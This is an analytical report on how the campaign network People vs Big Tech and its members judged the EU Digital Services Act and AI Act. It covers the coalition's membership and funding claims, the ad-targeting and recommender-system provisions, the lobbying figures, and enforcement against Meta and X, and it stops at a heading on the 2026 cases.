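# People vs Big Tech's assessments of the EU Digital Services Act and AI Act

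## The coalition, its demands and the two laws

People vs Big Tech is a European network of civil society organisations that campaigns for stricter rules on large technology companies such as Google and Meta. It formed in summer 2021, while EU institutions were working on the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and the risks their services create. The AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to how dangerous each use is, was then at an earlier stage. The coalition has repeatedly assessed the DSA in its own name, but most of the assessments of the AI Act come from its members.

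### Origin, money and the 71 million

Twelve organisations met in June 2021 to plan a campaign that would reach people outside the Brussels policy world, according to People vs Big Tech's *2021*, the coalition's account of its first six months. They gathered support for a short manifesto, the People's Declaration, which 113 organisations from 23 of the 27 EU member states and the UK had signed by the end of the year. Early signatories included Amnesty International, Reporters Sans Frontières and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, as well as much smaller groups.

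The founders deliberately kept the coalition's structure loose. They made a hashtag and a visual identity that any member could use, and members chose which actions to join. On its page for newcomers, *Join the fight for a better digital future*, the coalition writes: "We don't have leaders and we work in an informal way." It has since become a more formal organisation. *People vs. BigTech’s new Executive Director* announced the appointment of Ava Lee from Global Witness, a longtime member of the coalition, which now also has its own entry in the EU's register of lobbyists.

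People vs Big Tech, a network without leaders, names two supporters of its website. One is Ekō, an online campaigning group and coalition member that signed the Declaration in 2021 under its old name, SumOfUs. The other is Luminate Strategic Initiatives, part of the philanthropic organisation set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The coalition had a sizeable budget early on. Luminate's grant record lists US$950,000 to SumOfUs in 2022, for 14 months, under the title "People vs Big Tech 2022/23 Funding". Three later grants to Ekō, totalling $1.75 million, do not name the coalition in their titles.

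The coalition also claims a collective membership of 71 million citizens, a figure much less reliable than its number of organisations. When People vs Big Tech's *The People's Declaration* was first issued in August 2021, its 34 signatories claimed to represent 25,823,881 citizens across the EU. The later figure is 71,872,881, an increase of exactly 46,049,000, which suggests that someone added rounded membership totals to the old sum. The most likely main source is the European Trade Union Confederation, which is on later lists of signatories but not the first. It claims 45 million members in 42 European countries, not just the 27 in the EU. This is an inference, because the Declaration gives no breakdown, but if it is right, one signatory accounts for over 60% of the total.

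The groups also define "member" differently. Trade unionists pay dues. Avaaz, another online campaigning group and an original signatory, counts 69 million members worldwide, and one recipient of its emails became a member by signing a page called "Join Avaaz!". The same person may well belong to a union and be on two or three campaign mailing lists, and there is no sign that anyone removed the duplicates.

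In June 2024, People vs Big Tech's *The People's Declaration* had 122 numbered signatories (AI Forensics, which investigates platforms' algorithms, appears twice) and a citizen total of 71,872,881. By August 2026 the list had grown to 170 names, though the counter above it showed 155, and the citizen total had not changed.

The 71 million figure shows that organisations with large followings publicly backed the campaign, and roughly how many people it might reach through them. It cannot show how many separate EU citizens support the coalition, let alone whether they have read the Declaration or share a particular view of the DSA.

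### The People's Declaration

The signatories of 2021 made three demands, and these are the yardstick for the coalition's later judgments.

"Turn off the manipulation machine" is about recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what a user sees. The signatories held that these systems amplify hate speech and disinformation because companies tune them for "engagement", so the harm comes from the business model as well as from malicious outsiders. They wanted platforms to make their design less risky, give users real control over the algorithms and be held accountable if they failed. Most of these demands are hard to measure, but the coalition made them more concrete at the end of 2021, when it asked for recommender systems to be off by default.

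"Stop surveillance for profit" is the easiest demand to check. The signatories called for an end to surveillance advertising, which companies target using personal data about people's behaviour. They said the DSA and its sister law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the most powerful platforms, should end it. They also wanted to stop services from requiring users to accept profiling, and called for full transparency about online advertisements and enforcement of existing data rights. A ban on only some targeted advertising would be welcome but would not fully meet the demand.

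Under "Put people back in charge" the signatories asked for stronger regulators, with audit powers that companies could not game. They warned against repeating the enforcement failures of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018. This demand could be judged only after years of enforcement, not on the day of a vote or a deal.

The Declaration does not mention the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed four months earlier. Later versions are broader in some respects. The English text of June 2024 addresses lawmakers "globally" and opens its demands with "Legislation and regulation must" instead of referring to the DSA alone. People vs Big Tech discusses AI in a later self-description, under a revised third priority, "Break Open Big Tech". It objects that a few corporations dictate the direction of technologies like AI, and it calls for antitrust enforcement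 and public investment. This argument is about market power, so it provides no test for the AI Act, which classifies systems by the danger of their use, regardless of the size of the company that makes them.

### How an EU law comes about

Both laws followed the same steps, which the Council of the EU sets out in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The European Commission proposes a text. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law only if both accept the same wording. A committee prepares Parliament's position, and the full Parliament can vote on it. Such a vote, like the one on the DSA in January 2022, decides what Parliament's negotiators will ask for but does not make the text law.

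Parliament, Council and Commission bargain in closed meetings called trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 of these meetings between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Parliament's rules require its team to report back to the committee but do not provide for publishing the content of the talks.

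Once the negotiators have a deal, lawyers and translators finish the text, both institutions vote on it formally, and it appears in the Official Journal. Members of Parliament may still table amendments before they vote, but any change would reopen the talks with the governments. Del Monte cites a 2018 EU court ruling where the judges observed that most trilogue deals pass without substantial amendment. The law enters into force some weeks after publication. Its duties usually apply later, in stages, and a regulator can enforce them only once they apply.

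The timing is awkward for campaigners because a deal is news on the day negotiators strike it, but the full text comes later, when hardly anything can change. When the European Parliament announced the DSA agreement of 23 April 2022 in *Digital Services Act*, the text still needed work "at technical level". Two days later EU DisinfoLab (2022), a disinformation research group that campaigned alongside the coalition but is not on its lists of signatories, called the law a milestone. In the same press release it complained that the precise definition of a very large online platform remained vague. Verdicts from those days rest on summaries and insiders' accounts, and may need correcting against the published law.

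The coalition argued at the end of 2021 that trilogue secrecy lets negotiators go back on promises unless the public keeps up the pressure. According to Del Monte, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, similarly stressed in 2023 that citizens need access in time to influence the outcome. Four civil society organisations had asked for the latest negotiating table on the DMA.

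### The Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission's *The Digital Services Act*, the DSA covers services including marketplaces, social networks, app stores and travel platforms. It places heavier duties on larger services, and the heaviest on very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms publish their user numbers every six months so that the authorities can tell which ones meet the threshold. Allegro (2023), a Polish marketplace, reported 23.3 million that August, well below it.

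Two articles matter most for the coalition's first demand. Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess at least once a year the systemic risks that arise from its design or use. These include

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections or public security;
- harm to public health, to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

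Under Article 35, the platform must reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include changing its recommender system. Independent auditors check its compliance each year.

The platform makes the first assessment and picks the first remedies. The Commission, which alone enforces these two articles, can then object and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. National regulators supervise most other services. The wording of Article 35 therefore doesn't establish whether the manipulation machine is off. That depends on what the Commission accepts as effective, which is why so much of the coalition's later output is about enforcement.

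### The AI Act

The AI Act is closer to product safety law. AlgorithmWatch's *A guide to the AI Act, the EU’s new AI rulebook* (2022), which the Berlin research and advocacy group updated in June 2025, explains how the Act sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans some uses, such as systems that purposefully manipulate people to their detriment and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are those used for purposes that the Act lists as dangerous to safety or rights, such as selecting job applicants or deciding on welfare benefits. Their makers must control risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Members of the coalition later fought over two details of the high-risk rules: a filter that lets developers decide that their own system is not high-risk, and the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies must make before using a high-risk system.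 The Act places no new duties on most other systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, have separate rules because they can serve many purposes. Their makers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce what the Act calls "systemic risk", which has a different meaning in the DSA. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses, and to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

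Recommender systems are the coalition's main subject. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put those of very large social media platforms on the AI Act's high-risk list. The final Act does not list them as high-risk, so they remained chiefly a matter for the DSA.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 15 December 2020 | 21 April 2021 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | 20 January 2022 | 14 June 2023 |
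| Trilogue deal | 23 April 2022 | 9 December 2023 |
| Final votes (Parliament; Council) | 5 July; 4 October 2022 | 13 March; 21 May 2024 |
| Entry into force | 16 November 2022 | 1 August 2024 |
| First main duties | Largest platforms, from late August 2023 | Bans, 2 February 2025; general-purpose models, 2 August 2025 |
| Most remaining duties | 17 February 2024 | 2 August 2026, in the Act as adopted |

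In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws.

### Who is speaking

Public texts about these laws fall into three kinds, depending on who signed them. A coalition statement is one that People vs Big Tech published in its own name. A joint letter has several signatories, which may or may not include People vs Big Tech. A member statement comes from a single coalition member and does not carry the coalition's name.

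The coalition's website carries more than its own statements, so its positions are easy to confuse with those of other organisations. People vs Big Tech's list of DSA texts includes a checklist by 56 organisations for enforcement before the 2024 elections and a briefing led jointly with Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group and member. The coalition distinguishes to some extent between its own work and its members', writing in its list of achievements that "we" won the ban on using sensitive data for targeted advertising, while "our members" got the Commission to investigate Meta.

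Reactions to the January 2022 vote on the DSA varied widely in tone. Ekō told its supporters "WE WON" and called the text a historic win. The coalition's headline called the vote "significant". Avaaz wrote in an email that almost all the demands of citizens, experts and civil society had made it into the text "in some way", and described the Declaration's signatories as an ally, a coalition that "fought with us".

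A member's assessment is not automatically the coalition's, since signing the Declaration commits an organisation to three demands and little else. Members also have their own mandates, so a trade union confederation and a children's rights charity will look for different things in the AI Act. The Declaration contains no common position on that law. A coalition statement is likewise weak evidence of what any one of the 170 signatories thinks, unless that organisation has said so itself.

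## The Digital Services Act as agreed: what the coalition counted as won and lost, 2021–2022

People vs Big Tech assessed the DSA twice in 2022 before anyone outside the talks could read the final text, first in January, when Parliament voted on its negotiating position, and again in April, when the trilogue ended. Much of what it said is still accurate for the regulation the EU adopted that October. But after January, the negotiators dropped one of the coalition's wins, weakened another, and reversed one of its losses.

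### The verdicts

People vs Big Tech's first statement, *DSA Reactive* of 20 January, lists four main gains. MEPs had voted to ban targeted advertising based on sensitive data, and to make platforms keep giving fair access to users who turn targeted ads off. Late in 2021 they had defeated a broad trade secrets exemption, which the coalition feared would keep data from researchers. They had also voted down a "media exemption" that would have protected disinformation from any outlet calling itself media.

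The coalition regretted that Parliament had "missed a historic opportunity" to outlaw all ads based on personal data, and that its text gave victims of online abuse no appeal when a platform rejected their reports. Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German counselling centre for such victims, said the vote left millions of users "defenseless". SumOfUs (now Ekō) listed three wins in its message to supporters but did not mention either of these losses.

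Negotiators reached the deal shortly before 2am on 23 April. The coalition responded the same day with a second *DSA Reactive*, which called the law "a historic step forward" while acknowledging that the text had not yet been published. Its praise was conditional on the text living up to the negotiators' promises and on regulators enforcing it rigorously. Members warned against repeating the failure to enforce the GDPR.

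In the April statement, Sarah Andrew of Avaaz saw "the beginning of the end of the era of toxic social media", and SumOfUs spoke of "a massive victory". Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon was much less enthusiastic. She complained about secrecy and about the pace set by France, which chaired the Council, and said that having to comment on an unreleased text "tells something about EU politics". She thought the result might fall short of Panoptykon's initial hopes for an overhaul of the surveillance-based business model, though it included important protections.

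The coalition also quoted Amnesty International's Claudia Prettner, who called the deal a watershed. In Amnesty's own press release, *European Union*, she added that it was "a missed opportunity" to phase out all invasive surveillance-based advertising. The coalition left out this criticism, which made Amnesty seem more satisfied than it was.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 47 digital rights groups and experts, responded on 5 July, when Parliament approved the final text. Its statement on EUbusiness, *The DSA should pave the way for systemic change* (2022), also welcomed a victory, but its list of defects was longer and more specific than the coalition's. One was a new crisis mechanism, under which the Commission can order the largest platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health. EDRi said the Commission could extend these powers unilaterally.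 This appears to be wrong, because Article 36 allows the Commission to amend such a decision only on the recommendation of the board of national regulators.

### What the advertising ban covers

The ban on using sensitive data, which was in Article 24 in January, is in Article 26(3) of the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union. Online platforms may not show users ads "based on profiling" that uses special categories of personal data. Both terms come from the GDPR. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The special categories include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation.

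Suppose a travel company wants to sell pilgrimages to Catholics.

| What the company tries | Position under the DSA |
|---|---|
| A social network shows the ad to users whose profiles mark them as Catholic | Banned, with no exception for users who consent |
| The ad appears beside videos about Lourdes, whoever is watching | Legal, because nobody profiles the viewer |
| The network picks adults over 60 who like group travel | Legal, because the profile uses no sensitive data |
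| The network picks people who follow several parish pages | Open to argument: does following a parish page reveal a belief? |
| An ad network targets Catholics on a newspaper's website | Outside Article 26(3), though the GDPR still applies |
| The network picks 15-year-olds who like group travel, and knows their age | Banned by Article 28(2) |

Advertisers can often find a stand-in for a sensitive trait, such as parish pages for religion. In March 2022 the coalition said Parliament's version of the ban on targeting ads with sensitive data also covered inferences about sensitive characteristics. Article 26(3) of the final Act does not mention inferences, so its reach depends on how broadly regulators and courts read the GDPR's categories of sensitive data. EDRi pointed out that the ban leaves out ad networks because it applies only to platforms that show ads to their own users.

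The rule for minors is broader in that it bans profiling with any personal data, sensitive or not. But it applies only when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and the platform does not have to collect extra data to find out. Small companies are exempt from both bans unless they run a very large platform.

The coalition lost one of its January wins, fair access for people who refuse targeted ads. Article 26 does not require such access, and the coalition did not mention the point in April. The loss mattered because the People's Declaration had made a similar demand. Article 25 bans manipulative interface design, except for practices that the GDPR already covers. EDRi called the ban weak because it leaves out cookie and tracking banners, the most common kind of manipulative design.

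### The argument about small businesses

The industry's main argument against going further was that small firms need targeted ads. According to *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, Google warned that the DSA could block tools that would help European businesses recover from the pandemic. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent body's supporters include large tech companies, argued that targeted ads let start-ups and small firms reach new customers. In June 2021 research for Google, Copenhagen Economics estimated that provisions reducing personalised ads could cut EU GDP by €76 billion to €106 billion a year. The adopted law leaves most personalised advertising legal, so that range is a poor estimate of the law's cost.

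Campaigners replied that advertisers could choose ads by the content of a page instead of the reader's history, but that small firms were trapped because Google and Facebook dominated the market. They cited a YouGov poll of 617 leaders of small and medium-sized firms in France and Germany, commissioned by Amnesty and Global Witness. Amnesty International's *Don't let Big Tech fool you* (2022) describes the poll, and People vs Big Tech publicised it in the week of the January vote in *Small Businesses Want EU to Get Tough on Big Tech Ads*. Of those polled, 69% felt they had no option but to advertise with companies like Facebook and Google, 75% thought tracking-based ads undermine privacy and other human rights, and 79% wanted more regulation of how large platforms use personal data for targeting.

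The French results in YouGov's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022) complicate this. YouGov surveyed 306 leaders online from 4 to 7 January, and 62% of them used tracking-based ads at least occasionally. The questionnaire described these as ads based on "monitoring" people, which is not neutral wording. Half of the frequent users thought their customers would be comfortable with targeting by race or ethnicity, compared with 16% of those who never used such ads and so had the least to lose.

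Both sides can also cite the 69% figure, because a firm that feels it has no alternative may resent the platforms and still lose sales without the ads. Opinion polls can't establish whether firms would lose those sales.

The coalition commissioned its own poll for the trilogue and chose France because it was chairing the negotiations. YouGov surveyed 1,023 adults online from 21 to 23 March 2022 and weighted the answers to represent the French population. People vs Big Tech's *Vast Majority of French People Do Not Want to be Targeted* reports that 70% supported a ban on using sensitive data for targeted ads, including 42% who strongly supported it, while 10% strongly opposed it.

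This is decent evidence of French support for what became Article 26(3), but only slight evidence of opinion on a full ban. An earlier YouGov poll is more relevant to a full ban. It covered 2,034 regular social media users in France and Germany, according to Global Witness' *Do people really want personalised ads online?*. Global Witness' *Big blow for advertising on social media* reports that a majority opposed any use of their personal data to target them with ads, and 81% objected to targeting by religious views.

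### Appeals for people who report abuse

The gap that HateAid criticised in January closed during the trilogue. Ballon had urged the Council to keep its position, which was closer to the campaigners' on this point than Parliament's was. Article 20 now opens a platform's complaint system to "individuals or entities that have submitted a notice". If a woman reports a threatening post and the platform leaves it up, she has at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, which cannot be fully automated.

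If that fails, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to a certified outside body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind either side, and she can still go to court.

Rights groups had different concerns about content removal. Chantal Joris of ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation and EDRi member, expected the DSA's reporting system to make platforms delete too much legal content to limit their liability, while HateAid feared that they would delete too little. Article 20 helps with both concerns, since users whose posts are removed can use the same complaint system as those whose reports are rejected, but it does not remove the incentive Joris described.

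### Choosing another feed

Article 38 is the provision that most directly addresses the coalition's demand to "turn off the manipulation machine". It requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and, where they offer several options, to make switching easy. Neither article meets the coalition's demand that recommender systems be off by default.

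Panoptykon had wanted something more ambitious. In 2021 it fought for an amendment that would have forced very large platforms to allow third-party recommender systems, as Szymielewicz recalls in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*. A user could then have kept the same account and contacts while, say, a public broadcaster chose the order of the posts. Platforms would have had to open their content, and probably some user data, to outside providers, which raises privacy problems, but those providers would have had a reason to build a good feed.

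Under Article 38, the platform designs both the original feed and the alternative, and has little reason to make the alternative attractive. By February 2026, Szymielewicz was describing alternative feeds that were chronological or based on trending topics, often hard to find, and used by few people. Platforms can then argue that users prefer the original.

There was public support for some kind of intervention. Avaaz's *83% of people in Germany, France, Italy, and Spain want the EU* reports a YouGov poll for Avaaz in which 83% of people across the four countries wanted the EU to be able to demand changes to algorithms. But the question was about algorithms "found to be amplifying harmful content" that causes significant harm, and few people would defend such algorithms.

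### Data access and trade secrets

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under the first, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, but they must belong to a research organisation, and many campaign groups do not qualify as one. The second route covers data that is already public on the platform and is explicitly open to researchers at non-profit bodies. The coalition was therefore right to announce wider access for civil society, but that access is guaranteed only for the less revealing data.

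Its claim to have defeated the trade secrets exemption needs more qualification. In a letter to MEPs, EU DisinfoLab (2021) had asked that platforms not be able to cite "security or trade secrets as an excuse". Article 40(5) lets them cite both. A platform has 15 days after a request for internal data to ask the regulator to change the request because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, "in particular trade secrets".

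The clause doesn't give platforms a veto, because they must propose another way to provide the data, or suitable alternative data, and the regulator decides within a further 15 days. How much the clause hinders researchers depends on how readily regulators accept platforms' requests. Nobody could find out quickly, because the vetted route needed detailed rules, which the European Commission adopted only in July 2025 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*.

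### The media exemption and its return

The lead committee had already rejected the media exemption in November 2021, with only the Socialists and Democrats in favour, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update 30/11/2021* (2021). It came back for the January vote as amendments 511 and 513. Publishers made a serious argument for protection, warning in News Media Europe's *The Digital Services Act must safeguard freedom of expression online* (2022) that platforms could censor negative news about themselves or rewrite their terms to block stories.

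The coalition replied in People vs Big Tech's *MEPs Must Reject “Media Exemption” Loopholes in the DSA* that nobody had clearly defined "media" and that state-controlled outlets would benefit along with honest ones. Press regulators usually act after publication, by which time a false story has spread. The coalition also said the amendment would "effectively mandate" continued promotion of media content, a prediction about how platforms would behave. EU DisinfoLab's *The media exemption is now in the EUROPEAN MEDIA FREEDOM ACT* explains that platforms would leave media posts alone to avoid a long and costly process.

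SumOfUs counted the defeat of the exemption amendment as a victory over Big Tech, but the platforms did not want the exemption either. Their trade body, DOT Europe, later cited Parliament's January vote as a reason not to bring the exemption back.

The media exemption came back in the Commission's proposal for a European Media Freedom Act. Article 17 would let outlets declare themselves to be independent, regulated media. Before suspending their content for breaking its terms, a very large platform would have to do all it could to give them its reasons. Eighteen organisations objected in *People vs. Big Tech input into the European Media Freedom Act* (January 2023). They argued that the notice would delay action in the first hours, when a story goes viral, and that platforms would rarely check the declarations.

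The campaigners' concern about delay was reasonable, but "a free pass" was an overstatement. The duty did not apply to content that contributed to a systemic risk under the DSA, which could include much of the disinformation they feared. The campaign failed to remove the clause, and a version of it became Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act, adopted in 2024. That article normally gives recognised media 24 hours to reply before a platform restricts their content.

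### The €97 million and who got their way

In April People vs Big Tech contrasted its campaign with the tech companies' lobbying, which it put at €97 million a year. The figure comes from *The Lobby Network* (2021), a report by the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Social Europe's *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* explains that this is the combined spending of 612 companies, groups and business associations that lobby on the EU's digital policies.

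Big Tech accounted for less than a quarter of the €97 million lobbying budget. Decision Marketing's *Tech giants lobby Brussels ‘through the back door’* gives €5.75 million for Google, €5.55 million for Facebook, €5.25 million for Microsoft, €3.5 million for Apple and €2.75 million for Amazon, a total of €22.8 million. The coalition's wording is defensible if "tech companies" means the whole industry. But SumOfUs was wrong to tell supporters that Silicon Valley billionaires had a budget of €97 million "to fight this bill", because the money came from the whole sector and covered all digital policy.

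The total had risen to €113 million two years later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. Agence Europe's *Tech giants top lobbying spending* gives a 2026 figure of €73 million, but that covers only large technology companies, so it does not indicate a fall.

It is harder to tell whether the lobbying worked. SOMO says it defeated the full advertising ban because policymakers feared looking hostile to innovation and small firms. But SOMO's account draws on interviews with two campaigners who had followed the law from one side of the debate.

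Falkner's more systematic study, *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (2026), supports part of this. She collected 664 statements of policy demands from 280 specialist news articles and compared the options under discussion with the final law. On the four most disputed issues, including tracking, she found that the EU consistently leaned towards the platforms' preferences. She did not investigate why, so the study cannot show that lobbying caused it.

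Falkner also chose not to judge the law against the Commission's draft, because the draft had already ruled out some of the stronger options. That helps explain how campaigners could celebrate a law she considers timid. The defeat of the media exemption, for instance, was a success for the coalition, but it only stopped the draft from getting worse.

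## Enforcing the Digital Services Act: the coalition's verdicts, 2023–2026

People vs Big Tech writes on its website that, with the DSA, "the real work is making sure that law is enforced." From August 2023, when the largest platforms' duties began to apply, the coalition and its members advised the Commission on enforcement, mostly about recommender systems. The Commission took up few of their proposals at the time. In 2026 it began to challenge the design of feeds in terms close to theirs, though so far mostly in preliminary findings.

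### The checklist and the letters

*Safeguarding Europe's 2024 Elections*, the August 2023 election checklist on People vs Big Tech's website, is a joint letter from 56 organisations, ten of them global supporters. The organisations listed include coalition members such as Ekō and Panoptykon, but not the coalition itself.

The signatories wanted the Commission to make platforms publish plans for reducing systemic risks before national and EU votes. Platforms would also have to make their recommender systems safer all year round, employ decently paid moderators for every European language, give researchers real-time data, and stop using any observed or inferred data for political ads. Some of these demands went beyond the DSA, which does not regulate moderators' pay and whose ban on targeted advertising to adults covers only sensitive data.

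Platforms also had to submit their first risk assessments that month, with no official guidance on the format. People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* gave the Commission a list of things to look for. Katarzyna Szymielewicz and Dorota Głowacka, who drafted it, described six ways in which recommender systems might cause harm:

- promoting "borderline" posts that nearly break a platform's rules;
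- rewarding users who provoke strong reactions;
- boosting or suppressing particular users;
- personalising content in ways that damage people's health;
- using addictive features;
- personalising content in ways that discriminate.

They described these claims as hypotheses and acknowledged that researchers had too little data to separate the effects of design from ordinary human behaviour. They hoped the risk assessments would settle the question.

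In early 2024, 18 organisations, this time including People vs Big Tech, wrote to Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA. Their *Letter to Commissioner Breton* was less cautious, claiming "overwhelming evidence" of harm from feeds that profile their users. One of its two main examples was internal Meta research attributing 64% of extremist group joins to the company's algorithms. That figure came from a press report nearly four years old, and it concerns how people join groups, not how a feed orders posts. The other, more relevant example was Amnesty's finding that TikTok showed videos glorifying suicide to accounts of 13-year-olds within an hour of the accounts being created. This shows that a feed can do this, but not how often it happens.

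### How an engagement-ranked feed works

A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement goes through roughly these steps:

1. It records what each user watches, likes, shares and skips.
2. It picks out a pool of posts that the user might see next.
3. It predicts how likely the user is to react to each post, and for how long she will watch.
4. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest scores first.
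5. It records her reactions and uses them in the next round.

Suppose a feed scores each video by adding the expected seconds of viewing, 20 times the chance of a like and 60 times the chance of a share (these numbers are invented). A teenager told the app she likes cooking, but she has recently lingered on videos about dieting.

| | Diet video | Recipe video |
|---|---|---|
| Expected viewing time | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
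| Chance of a like | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of a share | 5% | 5% |
| Score | 45 | 32 |
| Score without viewing time | 5 | 7 |

The diet video ranks first because of viewing time; without it, the recipe would. If she watches to the end, the system will predict that she'll watch the next one too, but it cannot distinguish enjoying the video from finding it hard to look away.

The coalition set out its alternative in *Safe by Default* in March 2024, which Szymielewicz drafted with input from several other experts. The default feed would use only information that people had given for the purpose, such as declared interests or a tap on "show me less". Platforms would stop optimising for engagement and favour credible sources, posts that people said they valued, and posts that appealed to very different kinds of users. The coalition also wanted prompts to think before sharing, and an end to infinite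 scroll, autoplay and notifications that are on by default. Users could still choose a more personalised feed, including one from another company.

Some of these ideas conflict. A platform can only tell that a post appeals to very different users if it knows how those users differ, which is hard without some profiling. Someone must also decide which sources are credible. And if few people press the feedback buttons, the platform will have little information for ranking posts in the default feed.

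The briefing accepted that changes could cause new harms and said platforms should test them first. It also said the shift "cannot be achieved with one quick switch". Tanya O'Carroll, who led the coalition, was more impatient on the day of publication. "We have an immediate fix," she said in People vs Big Tech's *Momentum Grows to Tackle Toxic Social Media Algorithms* (2024), meaning that platforms could switch to a non-profiling feed before the European elections in June. She also said this would be only a first step, so the two statements are compatible. The largest platforms already had to offer such a feed under Article 38, so making it the default would have been much quicker than rebuilding the ranking system.

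### The election guidelines and the Irish code

The Commission published its election guidelines on 26 March 2024. They recommended more user control over feeds, wider data access for outsiders and a review after each election, with a public version. Kirkwood welcomed much of this in *What's missing from the Commission's guidelines*, an analysis for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, which had signed the letter to Breton. But she noted that the Commission had left out a ban on using observed and inferred data to target political ads, which the checklist had also demanded. The guidelines are not binding, although a platform that ignores them must show that its own measures are equally effective. The campaigners got some of the recommendations they wanted, but not compulsory election plans or a new default for feeds.

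Ireland came closer to changing the default for recommender systems. Its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had consulted on having video platforms turn off those based on profiling unless users chose them. This would have affected much of Europe, because many platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland. On 31 January 2024 more than sixty organisations, including People vs Big Tech, backed the idea in a letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2024). They cited a poll in which 82% of the Irish public supported it. The letter to Breton asked him not to block the plan and to recommend it across the EU.

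The measure was missing from the updated code of 27 May 2024. According to RTÉ's *ICCL expresses dismay as 'toxic' algorithms not covered by online safety code*, the regulator said it could better deal with recommender systems through the DSA, and pointed to the Commission's new investigations of TikTok and Meta. Johnny Ryan of the ICCL said the Commission appeared to have blocked Ireland, but he also said "we do not know why there was this U-turn".

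The campaigners had described the plan as more settled than it was. They praised the regulator's "decision" to require the change, while TikTok called it a possibility raised among supplementary measures. TikTok also argued that national rules going further than the DSA would undermine a law meant to be the same everywhere. This was a serious objection to national rules, because only the Commission enforces the DSA's duties on systemic risk, but it does not apply to the coalition's request to Breton, since the Commission can recommend the same measure under Article 35. The letter's signatories mistakenly cited point (c) of that article, which covers content moderation, instead of point (d), which covers recommender systems.

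### Meta and the claim for AI Forensics

People vs Big Tech bases its claim about the Meta investigation on research by AI Forensics, which found pro-Russian propaganda ads spreading on Meta's platforms. The coalition writes that the Commission cited this research when it opened proceedings. That makes AI Forensics a contributor, but it does not show that the Commission would not have investigated Meta without the research.

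These are almost certainly the proceedings that the Commission opened in April 2024. Their focus has since shifted somewhat from propaganda. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam ads, including AI-generated ones in which public figures appear to endorse investments. The Commission provisionally finds that Meta neither properly assessed nor reduced this risk, although the risk had hardly changed over Meta's first four annual assessments. The Commission's evidence includes public external sources and complaints it received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

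Another case against Meta has produced a firmer result. In *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that Meta must make its reporting and complaint systems easier to use within four months. That should help the people HateAid had in mind in 2022, who can't easily use their right to complain if the form is hard to find.

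Members have also used laws other than the DSA. Global Witness and partners in France and the Netherlands filed four complaints under equality and data protection law, alleging that Meta's algorithms discriminate against women when choosing who sees job ads.

### The fine on X

The Commission imposed the first DSA fine on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million on three grounds. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces these grounds through the 183-page decision.

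The first was the blue checkmark, which once showed that Twitter had verified an account's identity but which X now sells to subscribers. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. To find out what the mark meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up and a help page. The Commission found this design deceptive under Article 25.

X's public archive of advertisements broke Article 39. Nobody could search it by an ad's content or by who had paid for it, and each report took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, even if it was empty. The delay was artificial, because the search tool checked for updates exactly 100 times, at two-second intervals. The archive contained only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of French users.

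The last ground was researchers' access to public data under Article 40(12). X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of applications by May 2024. It also banned scraping, the automated collection of public posts, which researchers need to study its recommender system.

None of this directly tests the duties the coalition cared about most. The Commission did not find that X had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk, or that its feed was unlawful. Ranking came up only as part of the checkmark case, because paying subscribers' replies get more visibility. The data access ground matters indirectly, since outsiders need data to show that a feed causes harm. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the wider investigation of X, which covers illegal content and information manipulation, was still open in January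 2026.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Meanwhile, it has offered remedies, which the Commission accepted in July, as reported in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

### The 2026 cases

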